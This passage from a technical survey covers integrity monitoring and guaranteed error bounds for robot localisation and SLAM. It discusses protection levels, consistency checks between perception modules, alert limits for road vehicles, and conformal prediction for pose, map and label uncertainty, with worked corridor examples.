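$$g_j = \frac{\lvert e_j^{\top} H^{\dagger} f \rvert}{\lVert (I - HH^{\dagger})\, f \rVert}, \qquad \mathrm{PL}_j = \max_{S}\, g_{S,j}\;\bar\lambda + k\,\sigma_j .$$

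Here $e_j$ picks out direction $j$, $\bar\lambda$ is the largest fault residual that the test could miss with the permitted probability, and $k\sigma_j$ is the noise margin. The maximum covers every set $S$ of measurements that might be faulty together, assuming the most harmful fault in each set. If the designer allows any combination of measurements to be faulty, the protection level is infinite, because some faults change only the estimate and leave no residual. The bound therefore requires a list of possible faults and a probability for each.

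The robot compares the protection level with an *alert limit*, the largest error allowed for its task. If the protection level is higher, the system counts as unavailable, even though its estimate may be accurate. Very cautious bounds are safe but leave the robot without a usable position much of the time.

### Early tests on a drone and a car

Li and Waslander (2019), in *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization*, applied this calculation to ORB-SLAM2 as it located a small drone in an existing map. They used recordings from EuRoC, a dataset in which a laser tracker measured the drone's true position in a machine hall. They wanted a bound that held 99.73% of the time, which three standard deviations should provide if the noise model is right.

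With the system's default noise setting, three standard deviations covered the error along one axis in only 22 to 54% of frames, depending on the sequence. The protection level covered it in about 95% of frames on four sequences and 85% on the fifth. Some of this gain is automatic, because the protection level adds to the three-standard-deviation bound. When Li and Waslander assumed noisier image points, the protection level covered the error in about 95% of frames on the hardest sequence and nearly 100% on the others.

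They suspect map errors caused the poor result on the fifth sequence. When they used the system's own map and measured against the system's own path, the error fell from 3.2 to 1.1 cm. Image points can agree with one another even when the map is wrong, as with the fault shared by all five measurements. *Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry with On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level* (2026) includes map error in the bound. It describes possible errors as ellipsoids and adds the map's ellipsoid to the one for the robot's position within the map. The resulting bound is only as reliable as the ellipsoids it starts from.

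Visual measurements also have a far higher fault rate than satellite signals, often above 10%. Li and Waslander's method therefore removes the worst-fitting points until the rest pass the test, then computes the protection level assuming that at most one fault remains. Like many robust back ends, it assumes that false measurements disagree with each other, but identical doors can produce false measurements that agree. For the three remaining measurements near 13 m, the formula gives a protection level of 0.32 m, about a tenth of the actual error.

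In *SLAM-based Integrity Monitoring Using GPS and Fish-eye Camera*, Bhamidipati and Gao (2019) combined satellite signals with images from an upward-facing camera on a car. The images show which satellites are behind buildings. To detect faults in the images themselves, they looked for groups of neighbouring pixels that disagreed with the rest, since glare or shadow usually affects a whole patch at once.

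On a 100-second drive through Champaign, Illinois, adding the camera reduced the root-mean-square position error from 16.2 to 8.8 m. The mean protection level, the computed bound on that error, fell from 10.5 to 6.5 m, which the paper presents as an improvement. However, the reported spread implies an average error of about 8.6 m with the camera. This is higher than the mean protection level, so the error must have exceeded the protection level for part of the drive. One possible reason is that the formula considers only faults flagged by the system's own detector and adds no separate noise margin.

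### Landing by camera

Much of the recent work on learned components comes from aviation, where regulators already require integrity monitoring. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to find the four corners of a runway in a camera image and to give a standard deviation for each coordinate. A solver computes the aircraft's pose from these corners, projects the runway's known corners back into the image and tests the differences between the two sets. The four corners provide eight coordinates and the pose has six unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom for the test.

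In one failure, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No aircraft pose would make a runway of known length appear that way, so the residuals were large. When Valentin and colleagues applied the same shift to the predictions for their validation images, the test values were clearly separate from the normal ones. They give no detection rates for smaller shifts, which are harder to detect.

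The test also depends on the standard deviations the network predicts. If they are too small, the test raises false alarms, and if they are too large, it misses faults. The network was slightly overconfident on validation images, so the paper suggests increasing its standard deviations by about 20%. That correction may not hold for images unlike those in the dataset.

Valentin and colleagues also acknowledge that the test gets weaker as the errors of the four corners become more alike. If the errors are perfectly correlated, a wrong pose can fit the corners exactly, and the test detects no error. The same would happen if the network outlined a parallel runway of the same size.

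Bruvik and colleagues computed protection levels for this kind of system on a simulated runway 3 km long and 50 m wide, assuming one pixel of noise and accepting a risk of 1 in 100,000. At a distance of 2 km, the protection level exceeded 700 m along the runway, because a camera looking almost straight down the runway measures distance poorly. It was 24 to 52 m sideways and in height. If another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation, these figures fell to under 140 m along the runway, 2.5 m sideways and 6 m in height.

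Using more image points also reduces the protection level. At 1 km, with orientation unknown, going from 4 to 20 points cut it from over 400 m to about 32 m along the runway. In the analysis, the noise part shrinks with the square root of the number of points, and the fault part shrinks faster. This assumes that every point adds independent information, but twenty points along one painted edge might all be wrong together if the network mistakes the edge.

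The fault probabilities are the least certain input. Bruvik and colleagues assume that each point fails independently, once in 10,000 images, and note that no calibrated figures exist for neural networks. Under that assumption, two of the four corners fail together about 6 times in 100 million images, which is negligible. But the 184 m mistake moved both far corners at once. If such a confusion happened once in 10,000 images, its probability would be ten times the entire accepted risk. Four corners are also too few to bound such a fault, because the two good corners provide only four numbers for six unknowns.

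*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) adds calibrated uncertainties to an existing keypoint network and discards uncertain points before estimating the aircraft's position. Discarding points weakens the residual test. If one of four corners is discarded, the other three provide six measurements for the six unknowns of a full pose, so they will always appear consistent. A system that gets its orientation from another source has only three unknowns, so it can still check consistency with three corners.

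### Comparing one module with another

A robot with several sensors can compare its modules' outputs without knowing how the modules work. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) develops the theory behind such comparisons, with a localisation system as its case study, and finds that checking consistency over time can make faults easier to identify.

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, tested the idea on obstacle detection in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, running in a simulator. Every 0.3 seconds, their monitor compared the obstacles reported by the camera, the lidar, the radar and the module that fuses their outputs. Each comparison checked whether two modules agreed on the number of obstacles, their positions (to within 2.5 m) and their classes.

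With most of the methods tested, more than 90% of the alarms were genuine and the monitor caught more than 80% of the faults. The simplest rule, which raised an alarm whenever any comparison failed, was right in 89% of cases. Identifying which part had failed was harder. A factor graph that combined all the comparisons was correct for 85% of the faults it identified, but it found only 67% of all faults. The test scenarios were designed to provoke faults. Faults are rarer in ordinary driving, so a larger share of the alarms there would probably be false.

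Comparison fails when the modules make the same mistake. In a separate scenario, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. The radar detected it but the camera did not, which triggered an alarm. The deer was then outside the radar's field of view for a few metres, and the camera and lidar both missed it. Because both outputs showed a clear road, the alarm stopped.

Antonante and colleagues calculated how many simultaneous failures such a monitor is certain to identify. For this system, the number is five if a comparison always fails when either module is wrong. It drops to three if two wrong modules may happen to agree, and under a still weaker assumption about the comparisons there is no guarantee. Wrong sources can also agree about position. Two networks trained on similar images may well fail for the same reason, which wheel odometry and a camera rarely do.

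### Predicting failure from the data

Other monitors try to predict failure from the images or from the SLAM system's internal signals. Image quality alone predicts failure poorly. *A Framework for Reproducible Benchmarking and Performance Diagnosis of SLAM Systems* (2024) reports that image measures changed around when tracking failed on a drone flight, but that no value guaranteed a failure. Image measures also miss causes such as a blocked view or a broken sensor.

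*From Perfect to Noisy World Simulation* (2024) examines SplaTAM-S, a neural SLAM system that compares each new image with one rendered from its map. Larger mismatches between the two tended to accompany larger final trajectory errors, so a high mismatch is a useful warning. Where places look alike, however, a low mismatch is weaker evidence that the trajectory is accurate.

For place recognition, *Improving Visual Place Recognition Based Robot Navigation By Verifying Localization Estimates* (2024) describes a small neural network trained to judge whether a match is correct. In one real-world experiment, the robot used odometry to work out its current position from the best verified match on its recent path. The mean error along the route fell from about 2.0 to 0.5 m, and the share of correct position estimates rose from about 97 to 99%. Detectors of deliberately altered images, discussed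 earlier, can help in a similar way even when they are far from perfect.

Rajule and colleagues detected silent failure in the dark without an extra network. MASt3R-SLAM produces unusually high agreement between keyframes in near-darkness, and they used this as the alarm. With a threshold of 0.65, it flagged 9 of 11 failed runs and none of 55 working ones. They chose the threshold on these same runs, so the figures are optimistic. On a walking robot with a different camera, a working run reached 0.72 and caused a false alarm.

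The failure also delays its own detection, because the system calculates this agreement only when it adds a keyframe, and it adds hardly any in the dark. The first reading came between 5.6 and 10.5 seconds into the sequence. The map can also be wrong when the reading is normal. With the weights adapted for low light, one run had a normal value of 0.37, although 97% of its accepted matches were wrong.

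Chauhan and colleagues built a monitor to predict silent failure in SLAM systems that have no check of their own, and report that it failed. They had set the criteria for success in advance. In the darkest tests, the monitor scored 0.500, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of failures from successes. A simple estimate of how much light reached the camera did better and took 1.7 ms, while the monitor took 60 to 100 times as long.

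Few of these studies report both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate on data not used to tune the monitor. A robot that checks itself ten times a second needs a very low false-alarm rate. A rate of 1% per check would produce a false alarm every ten seconds on average, while the rate of 1 in 100,000 that Bruvik and colleagues assume for each test would produce one about every three hours.

### How much error a road vehicle can tolerate

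Whether a protection level is tight enough depends on the alert limit. For a car on a straight road, the sideways limit is half the difference between the lane's width and the car's. A car 2.1 m wide in a 3.6 m lane has 0.75 m on each side. On a curve, the limit is smaller because the corners of the car swing out, and it also depends on the error along the road.

*Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) derives sideways limits of 0.72 m for highways and 0.33 m for local streets. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) adds looser limits for a system that only has to identify the car's lane or road. The table lists the sideways limit first, then the limit along the road.

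| Task | Local street | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within the lane | 0.33 m / 0.33 m | 0.72 m / 1.50 m |
| Knowing which lane | 1.38 m / 3.23 m | 1.77 m / 4.40 m |
| Knowing which road | 2.89 m / 3.23 m | 3.57 m / 4.40 m |

These limits have to cover the combined errors in position, heading and the map, so the position error alone must be smaller than the limit. *Operational requirements for localization in autonomous vehicles* (2023) argues that the limit should also vary with the type of lane boundary and the speed limit. Drifting onto an empty shoulder is less dangerous than drifting into the next lane.

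If the robot with five good measurements allowed for one fault, its protection level would be 0.29 m, which just meets the local-street limit. Allowing for two agreeing faults raises this to 0.39 m, which is acceptable only on a highway. Bhamidipati and Gao obtained 6.5 m with GPS and a camera, which is too large even to determine which road the car is on, and the true error was often larger.

The required probabilities are harder to check than the distances. The 2023 study describes a framework that permits one lane departure in 100 million hours. No test drive can measure a rate that low, and a few minutes of recorded flight can only show whether a bound holds in roughly 95 or 99% of frames. Claims about rarer failures depend on the fault model, which is still mostly assumed for neural networks.

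### After the alarm

The mildest response is to ignore the suspect measurement and continue on odometry. How long this is safe depends on how fast the odometry drifts and on the alert limit. If a car starts from an exact position and its odometry drifts by 0.5% of the distance travelled, its position error reaches a limit of 0.33 m after 66 m, which takes less than five seconds at 50 km/h. An aircraft whose camera is marked unavailable can rely on other instruments, provided they do not share the camera's weaknesses.

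To ignore a wrong measurement, the robot must know which one it is, and a residual test alone only shows that something is wrong. With five measurements, the robot can leave out each in turn and check whether the other four agree. If it has only two and they disagree, it cannot tell which to drop. Bruvik and colleagues leave identifying and excluding the wrong measurement, and the effect of this on the protection level, for future work.

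A robot can also respond to an alarm by changing its software, but this helps only if the alternative works in the conditions that caused the alarm. Rajule and colleagues used their alarm to switch MASt3R-SLAM to the low-light weights during a run. On one dark sequence, the number of keyframes rose from 7 to 187, but the trajectory error was still 1.27 m. On the walking robot, the switched system lost tracking, as it had when it used those weights from the start.

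For a ground vehicle, slowing down or stopping is often the safest choice. Antonante and colleagues repeated the deer scenario ten times in different light and weather. On average, the first alarm came 7.5 seconds before the collision, and the car needed about one second to stop. They calculated this margin but did not connect the monitor to the brakes. Stopping on a false alarm is also risky, as the crash of Pony.ai's test car showed.

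Unlike a satellite receiver, a SLAM system keeps adding to its map after a fault begins. If the alarm comes ten seconds late and the robot moves at 1 m/s, the last 10 m of its map may contain landmarks in the wrong place. The robot then has to drop the false measurement and also remove or re-estimate everything it mapped from the wrong pose.

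## Guaranteed error regions from calibrated perception

A protection level depends on assumed fault probabilities, which are mostly guesses for neural networks. *Conformal prediction* uses recorded errors instead. Engineers run the trained model on examples with known answers, then use its errors to calculate a bound that the next error will stay within with a stated probability. This requires no formula for the noise or list of possible faults, but the next error has to come from the same process as the recorded ones.

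### A bound from ranked errors

Suppose engineers use a detector to measure 99 distances that they also know from a survey. They sort the 99 errors by size and take the 90th smallest as the bound. If the next error comes from the same process, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest and therefore within the bound.

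Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give the general rule. Let $R_{(1)} \le \dots \le R_{(n)}$ be the $n$ calibration errors in order of size. For a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the bound is

$$\hat q = R_{(m)}, \qquad m = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil ,$$

where $\lceil\cdot\rceil$ means rounding up. With nine errors and a 5% miss rate, the rule asks for the tenth smallest of nine, so the bound is infinite. The next error has a 10% chance of being larger than all nine, so no finite bound from so few examples can promise 95%.

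The ranking argument requires the calibration errors and the new error to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent errors from one fixed distribution meet this condition. The 90% coverage is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With 99 calibration errors, the coverage from a particular set varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

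### From image points to a region of poses

For SLAM, a bound on image points has to become a bound on a pose. Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, do this for objects with a known 3D shape. For each marked keypoint $k$ on the object, a network assigns a probability to every pixel. Let $q_k$ be the most probable pixel, $p_k$ its probability and $y_k$ the keypoint's true position in the image. The score of an image is that of its worst keypoint:

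$$s = \max_k \; p_k \lVert y_k - q_k \rVert .$$

Applying the quantile rule to the scores of 200 calibration images gives a bound $\hat s$. In a new image, each true keypoint should lie within a circle of radius $\hat s/p_k$ around $q_k$, which is larger where the network's confidence is lower. Because the score uses the worst keypoint, the stated probability applies to all the keypoints lying within their circles at once.

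Each circle rules out every pose that would put its keypoint outside it. The poses that remain are

$$\big\{ (R,t) : \lVert \Pi(R Y_k + t) - q_k \rVert \le \hat s/p_k \ \text{ for every } k \big\},$$

where $Y_k$ is the keypoint's position on the 3D model and $\Pi$ is the camera projection. This is an example of *set-membership estimation*, which keeps every answer that the error bounds allow instead of looking for the best one. The region contains the true pose exactly when every circle contains its true keypoint, so no coverage is lost in this step. If the object is a landmark with a known place on the map, the same region also bounds the pose of the camera.

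Because the region has an irregular shape, Yang and Pavone average sampled poses to get an estimate, then use a convex relaxation to bound the distance from that estimate to the farthest pose in the region. Each bound takes about 8 seconds to compute.

On the LineMOD Occlusion dataset, which shows eight objects on a cluttered table, coverage was generally within 5 percentage points of the 90% and 60% targets. This slightly overstates the agreement, because the 1,214 test images included the 200 calibration images. Coverage can be high even when the estimates are poor. For an egg box, the averaged pose met the accuracy criterion in fewer than 1 in 500 images, yet the region still had about 90% coverage. Some rotation bounds reached 180°, which rules out no orientation.

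Applying a robust cost to each keypoint's score changes nothing here, although robust costs helped the back ends described earlier. The quantile rule uses only the ranking of the scores, and a cost that rises with the error doesn't change that ranking. One badly placed keypoint can still make an image's score very large.

### Enclosing the region in an ellipsoid

A planner can handle an ellipsoid more easily than an irregular region. Shaikewitz, Georgiou and Carlone (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation*, find one with a generalised form of the *S-lemma*, a result about quadratic inequalities. Write each constraint on the pose $x$ as $g_i(x) \le 0$ and the ellipsoid as $w(x) \le 0$. Then look for weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$ such that

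$$w(x) \le \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i(x) \quad \text{for every } x .$$

If a pose meets all the constraints, the right side is zero or negative, so $w(x)$ is also zero or negative and the pose lies inside the ellipsoid. The equations that define a valid rotation are added in the same way, with weights of either sign. Finding the weights and the smallest ellipsoid together is a convex problem, so the solver needs no starting guess for the ellipsoid's size or shape.

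A corridor version can be solved by hand. One measurement puts the robot within 20 cm of 10.0 m, and another puts it within 20 cm of 10.2 m, so it must be between 10.0 and 10.2 m. With a weight of ½ on each constraint, the sum is $(x-10.1)^2 - 0.03$, which is at most zero from 9.93 to 10.27 m. This range contains the correct one but is 1.7 times as wide. Replacing the constant weights with polynomials in $x$ tightens the result, which approaches the smallest possible ellipsoid as the degree of the polynomials rises.

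On LineMOD Occlusion, constant weights took 39 ms per object and gave a median position region of 2.7 litres. The next level took 548 ms and gave 0.29 litres, and a third took 7.7 seconds but reduced this only to 0.19 litres. Shaikewitz and colleagues' reimplementation of Yang and Pavone's method took 238 ms at the first level and 3.7 seconds at the second. Its position regions were often orders of magnitude larger, mainly because it uses a sphere. A single image determines an object's direction much more precisely than its distance, so the region of possible positions is long and thin, and a sphere around it is mostly empty.

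The table shows the percentage of cases in which each kind of region contained the truth, with a permitted miss rate of 10% for each keypoint.

| Dataset | Single keypoints | Pose region | Ellipsoid, constant weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone video of a model car | 90.9 | 56.5 | 86.5 |
| LineMOD Occlusion | 90.7 | 68.5 | 91.1 |
| YCB-Video, tabletop objects | 93.0 | 72.9 | 90.9 |

Coverage drops in the middle column because Shaikewitz and colleagues calibrated each keypoint separately, but the pose region requires all of them to be within their bounds at once. With ten keypoints, the guaranteed coverage is 0%. It would be 35% if the misses were independent and 90% if they always happened together. The ellipsoids come close to 90% by coincidence, since they are loose enough to include many true poses that the exact region excludes. Yang and Pavone's guarantee doesn't lose coverage this way,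 because scoring the worst keypoint already covers all of them, although Shaikewitz and colleagues present the loss as a correction to that guarantee.

They also tested the usual alternative, a Gaussian model linearised around the estimate. Its nominal 99% region contained the true pose in 97% of the LineMOD images and 95% of the YCB images, but in only 39% of the drone images. Part of the shortfall on the first two datasets may come from imprecise hand-labelled poses.

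### Polytopes for a whole map

These methods bound one pose from one image. *Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a path and a map. It describes each unknown by a *polytope*, a flat-faced region defined by linear inequalities. Three operations pass these regions between poses and landmarks, and each returns a region that contains the true value if its input regions contain theirs.

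In a corridor, the polytopes are intervals and the operations are sums. For example, a robot might be between 9.9 and 10.1 m along it and measure a plant as 5 m away, with an error of at most 20 cm.

- **Mapping** adds the two ranges, which puts the plant between 14.7 and 15.3 m.
- **Pose tracking** works backwards from the map. If the robot later measures 3 m to the same plant, it must be between 11.5 and 12.5 m.
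- **Pose composition** adds a relative motion to an earlier pose. If the robot moved 2 m with an error of at most 10 cm, it is between 11.8 and 12.2 m.

Rotation makes the three-dimensional case difficult. For mapping, Zeng and colleagues fix the directions of the polytope's faces and calculate how far out each face must be to enclose every possible position of the landmark. The exact problem is not convex, so they solve a relaxation, which may put a face too far out but never too far in. Pose tracking uses a much simpler method, which takes the smallest ball around the measured point's region, expands the landmark's mapped region by the ball's radius, and keeps all the poses that put the ball's centre inside the expanded region. The table gives average run times with about 19 points per frame.

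| Operation | Run time |
|---|---|
| Mapping | 9.3 s |
| Pose tracking | 0.0036 s |
| Pose composition, joint relaxation | 12 s |
| Pose composition, rotation and position separately | 0.5 s |
| Update after a loop closure | 591 s for 20 frames |

The faster form of composition makes the regions grow more quickly. Zeng and colleagues describe their MATLAB program as a research prototype for offline use.

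They checked containment by drawing 1,000 poses from the exact region in each of six trials. Their polytopes contained all the poses, as did the regions from GRCC, an older method that also encloses the exact region from outside. CLOSURE, which approximates the exact region from inside, contained between 10 and 87% of the poses. These trials test only the geometry, because the simulated errors were generated to stay within the stated bounds.

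In a simulated run, a Gaussian model's nominal 99% regions missed 9 of 20 poses and 26 of 120 landmarks, while the polytopes contained all of them. The Gaussian regions were generally smaller, but with only about five points per frame, the Gaussian position region reached 2.6 times the volume of the polytope by frame 30. The Gaussian model ignored the constraints that make a matrix a valid rotation, so a better Gaussian method might have done well in both comparisons.

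The polytopes grow quickly between loop closures because the worst-case bounds for each step are summed. In the corridor with 40 one-metre steps and a standard deviation of 10 cm per step, the 99% bound for one step is 26 cm, so the total for 40 steps is 10.3 m. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, the 99% bound on their sum is only 1.6 m. The wider bound can still hold when the errors are not independent. It easily contains the 2 m error from the motion network that overestimated distance by 5%, which exceeds the Gaussian bound.

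### How guarantees combine over a run

A run uses many measurements, and the region for the whole path is guaranteed to contain the true path only if all their error bounds hold. By the *union bound*, the chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the individual chances. With fifty measurements and a miss rate of 0.2% each, all the bounds therefore hold with a probability of at least 90%, however the errors depend on one another. If the misses were independent, the probability would be 90.5%, only slightly higher than the union bound guarantees.

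The calibration set has to grow with the number of measurements. A miss rate of 0.2% requires at least 499 calibration errors, and with exactly 499 the bound is the largest of them. At ten detections a second, a ten-minute run contains 6,000 measurements. For 90% joint coverage, each can have a miss rate of only 1 in 60,000, which requires at least 59,999 calibration errors. With exactly that many, the bound is again the largest error, so a single outlier can set it for every measurement.

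This arithmetic limits what Zeng and colleagues' main experiment can guarantee. They used Replica, a dataset of photorealistic indoor scenes, with a miss rate of 1% per match and 15 matches for each pair of consecutive frames. The guaranteed joint coverage is 85% for one pair, and after seven pairs the union bound gives no guarantee. The regions still enclosed the true paths and maps in the examples shown, which is encouraging, but the stated miss rate does not guarantee this for a path of that length.

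Engineers can also apply Yang and Pavone's worst-case scoring to a whole run. If they record the largest error in each of nine calibration runs, the largest of those nine errors will bound every error in a tenth run with 90% probability. Only the runs need to be exchangeable, so errors within a run can be correlated to any degree. But each run counts as a single example, so 99% coverage would take 99 calibration runs.

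### When conditions change after calibration

Consecutive video frames are a poor calibration set because their errors are related. Yang and Pavone point out that exchangeability typically fails for a single video sequence. Their dataset avoided the problem because its creators had taken at most one image from each of many evenly spaced viewpoints. Shaikewitz and colleagues calibrated on 200 random frames from the drone video and tested on the rest. Random selection makes the two sets exchangeable, but a robot can't calibrate on frames from a flight it hasn't made yet.

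For YCB-Video, calibration used the more realistic option of 2,000 synthetic images. With a 90% target, 93% of the keypoints were within their bounds, but with a 60% target, only 47% were. A check at one coverage level may therefore miss a failure at another.

Coverage can also vary within one person's recordings. In *Adaptive Geodesic Conformal Prediction for Egocentric Camera Pose Estimation*, Pathak and Seifi (2026) bounded the predicted pose of a head-worn camera in kitchens. For each of 12 people, they calibrated on the first half of the footage and tested on the second. Coverage was about 90% overall but only about 60% on the hardest quarter of frames, which they regard as a basic failure of using one threshold for all frames.

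Much of this gap follows from how the hardest quarter is defined. It consists of the frames with the largest errors, so it contains all the misses. If 10% of all frames are misses, they make up 40% of that quarter. The figures for individual people are more informative. Coverage in the hardest quarter was 24% for one person and 86% for another, which means their overall coverage was about 81% and 96%. Half of a person's archived footage was therefore not enough to calibrate reliably for the other half.

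Pathak and Seifi divide each error by a predicted difficulty before ranking, so that hard frames get larger regions. For predictions ten frames ahead, coverage of the hardest quarter rose from about 75% to 93%, while overall coverage barely changed. They give no region sizes, so it is unclear how much larger the regions had to be for this improvement.

Changed weather can do more damage. If fog doubles the spread of a detector's Gaussian errors, a 90% bound from clear days holds only 59% of the time. An attacker can also deliberately choose inputs that were missing from the calibration data. Unlike an estimation contract, a conformal bound has no protection against this. On Malone and colleagues' altered Oxford images, the network that the images were designed to fool would have broken a 3 m error bound about three times in four.

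Barber and colleagues calculate how much coverage such changes can cost. Each calibration example gets a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance, and the bound becomes a weighted quantile. The coverage is then at least

$$1 - \alpha - \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i}{1 + \sum_i w_i},$$

where $d_i$ measures how much the distribution of the data would change if example $i$ traded places with the new one. It runs from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete one. Take 99 calibration errors, of which 50 come from fog like today's and 49 from clear days that are completely different. With equal weights, the guarantee drops from 90 to 41%. Giving the clear days no weight restores 90%, but only 50 examples are left. If all 99 come from clear days, the robot has to choose between a worthless guarantee and an infinite bound.

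Weights that favour recent examples suit gradual change. Barber and colleagues' weighted method stayed close to its 90% target on Australian electricity-use data, while the ordinary method fell far below it for a long stretch. They also describe an older weighting method, by Tibshirani and colleagues, that corrects for a known change in the inputs. This older method requires the ratio of each input's probability under the new and old conditions, which is very hard to estimate for camera images. It also assumes that the relation between input and correct answer stays the same.

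Another method, by Gibbs and Candès, compares the coverage achieved so far with the target and adjusts the bound as the data arrive. A robot could use it only where it learns its true error soon afterwards, for example from numbered wall tags. Otherwise it would have to judge its coverage by its own position estimate, which may be wrong.

Robots in a team can also exchange a few numbers with their neighbours and combine their maps of free and occupied space. *Finite-Sample Conformal Coverage Recovery via Fusion under Degraded Local Guarantees* (2026) tests this in simulation, assuming that correlation along each robot's path has weakened that robot's guarantee. The combined map reached the target coverage, partly by leaving some areas unclassified. The unclassified share shrank when more robots could communicate with one another.

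### When the match is wrong

A bound calibrated on correct matches does not apply to a false one. In the first corridor example, the robot stands at 10 m and mistakes the door at 12 m for the window at 13 m. The 99% bounds are 1.29 m for odometry and 26 cm for the detector, so odometry places the robot between 8.71 and 11.29 m, and the false match places it between 10.74 and 11.26 m. Because these ranges overlap, the method returns their intersection, 10.74 to 11.26 m. This region is nominally guaranteed to contain the true position but misses it by 74 cm.

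A correct match to another landmark would allow 9.74 to 10.26 m, so no position fits all the constraints. Zeng and colleagues suggest rejecting a loop closure that produces an empty region. They also warn that a wrong closure can produce a non-empty region that excludes the true position. Like a residual test, an empty region shows that some bound has failed but not which one.

Zeng and colleagues point out that conformal prediction remains valid with false matches if the calibration data contain them at the same rate as in use, though more outliers usually mean larger regions. How much larger depends on the permitted miss rate. If 5% of the robot's matches are false and off by about 1 m, while the rest have the usual 10 cm standard deviation, a 90% bound is 19 cm. This bound permits 10% misses, which include nearly all the false matches. A 99% bound is about 1.1 m. Once the permitted miss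 rate is lower than the rate of false matches, the bound must be about as large as the distance between the objects the robot confuses. For a false loop closure between two distant places, that could be hundreds of metres.

The Replica experiment does not show how serious this would be in practice. Zeng and colleagues used the true relative pose of the two frames to reject false matches, but a robot would not know that pose. They also left out loop closures, where a false match does the most harm.

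### Sets of labels

A system can also apply the quantile rule to labels. The score of a calibration example is one minus the probability the network gave to the correct label. If $\hat q$ is the resulting bound, the system keeps every label with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$. *Seeing with Partial Certainty* (2025) uses this rule to match rooms to written descriptions, so a robot gets a short list of possible places when the network is unsure.

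*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) computes such a set for every observed cell of a labelled map. The method scores each calibration environment by the worst label error over all cells, times and robot paths, so the guarantee holds jointly over a whole mission. In practice, this worst case is approximated with a finite number of paths. The planner assumes the most cautious label in each set. If the robot must stay 3 m from cars and 1 m from trees, it keeps 3 m from anything that might be a car. When this leaves no safe route, the robot explores until the sets shrink.

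The method assumes that the robot's pose is known. If the pose is wrong, correct labels end up in the wrong cells, and the guarantee no longer applies. The method therefore protects the plan from label errors but does not protect the position estimate.

Label sets could also protect the position estimate if the system used them for data association. With the set {door, window}, the corridor robot would keep both matches, and its region would be two intervals, 9.74 to 10.26 m and 10.74 to 11.26 m, the first of which contains the true position. If the label sets omit the true label at most 5% of the time and the distance bound fails at most 1% of the time, the union bound gives at least 94% coverage for a single detection.

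The sets are useful only if the network's confidence is lower on hard cases than on easy ones. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence would have to include both labels in every set to reach 95% coverage, so the sets would carry no information. If it is less confident about glass doors, it can return one label for most doors and both for the glass ones. The robot would then need a further measurement, such as reading a numbered wall tag, only when it sees a glass door.
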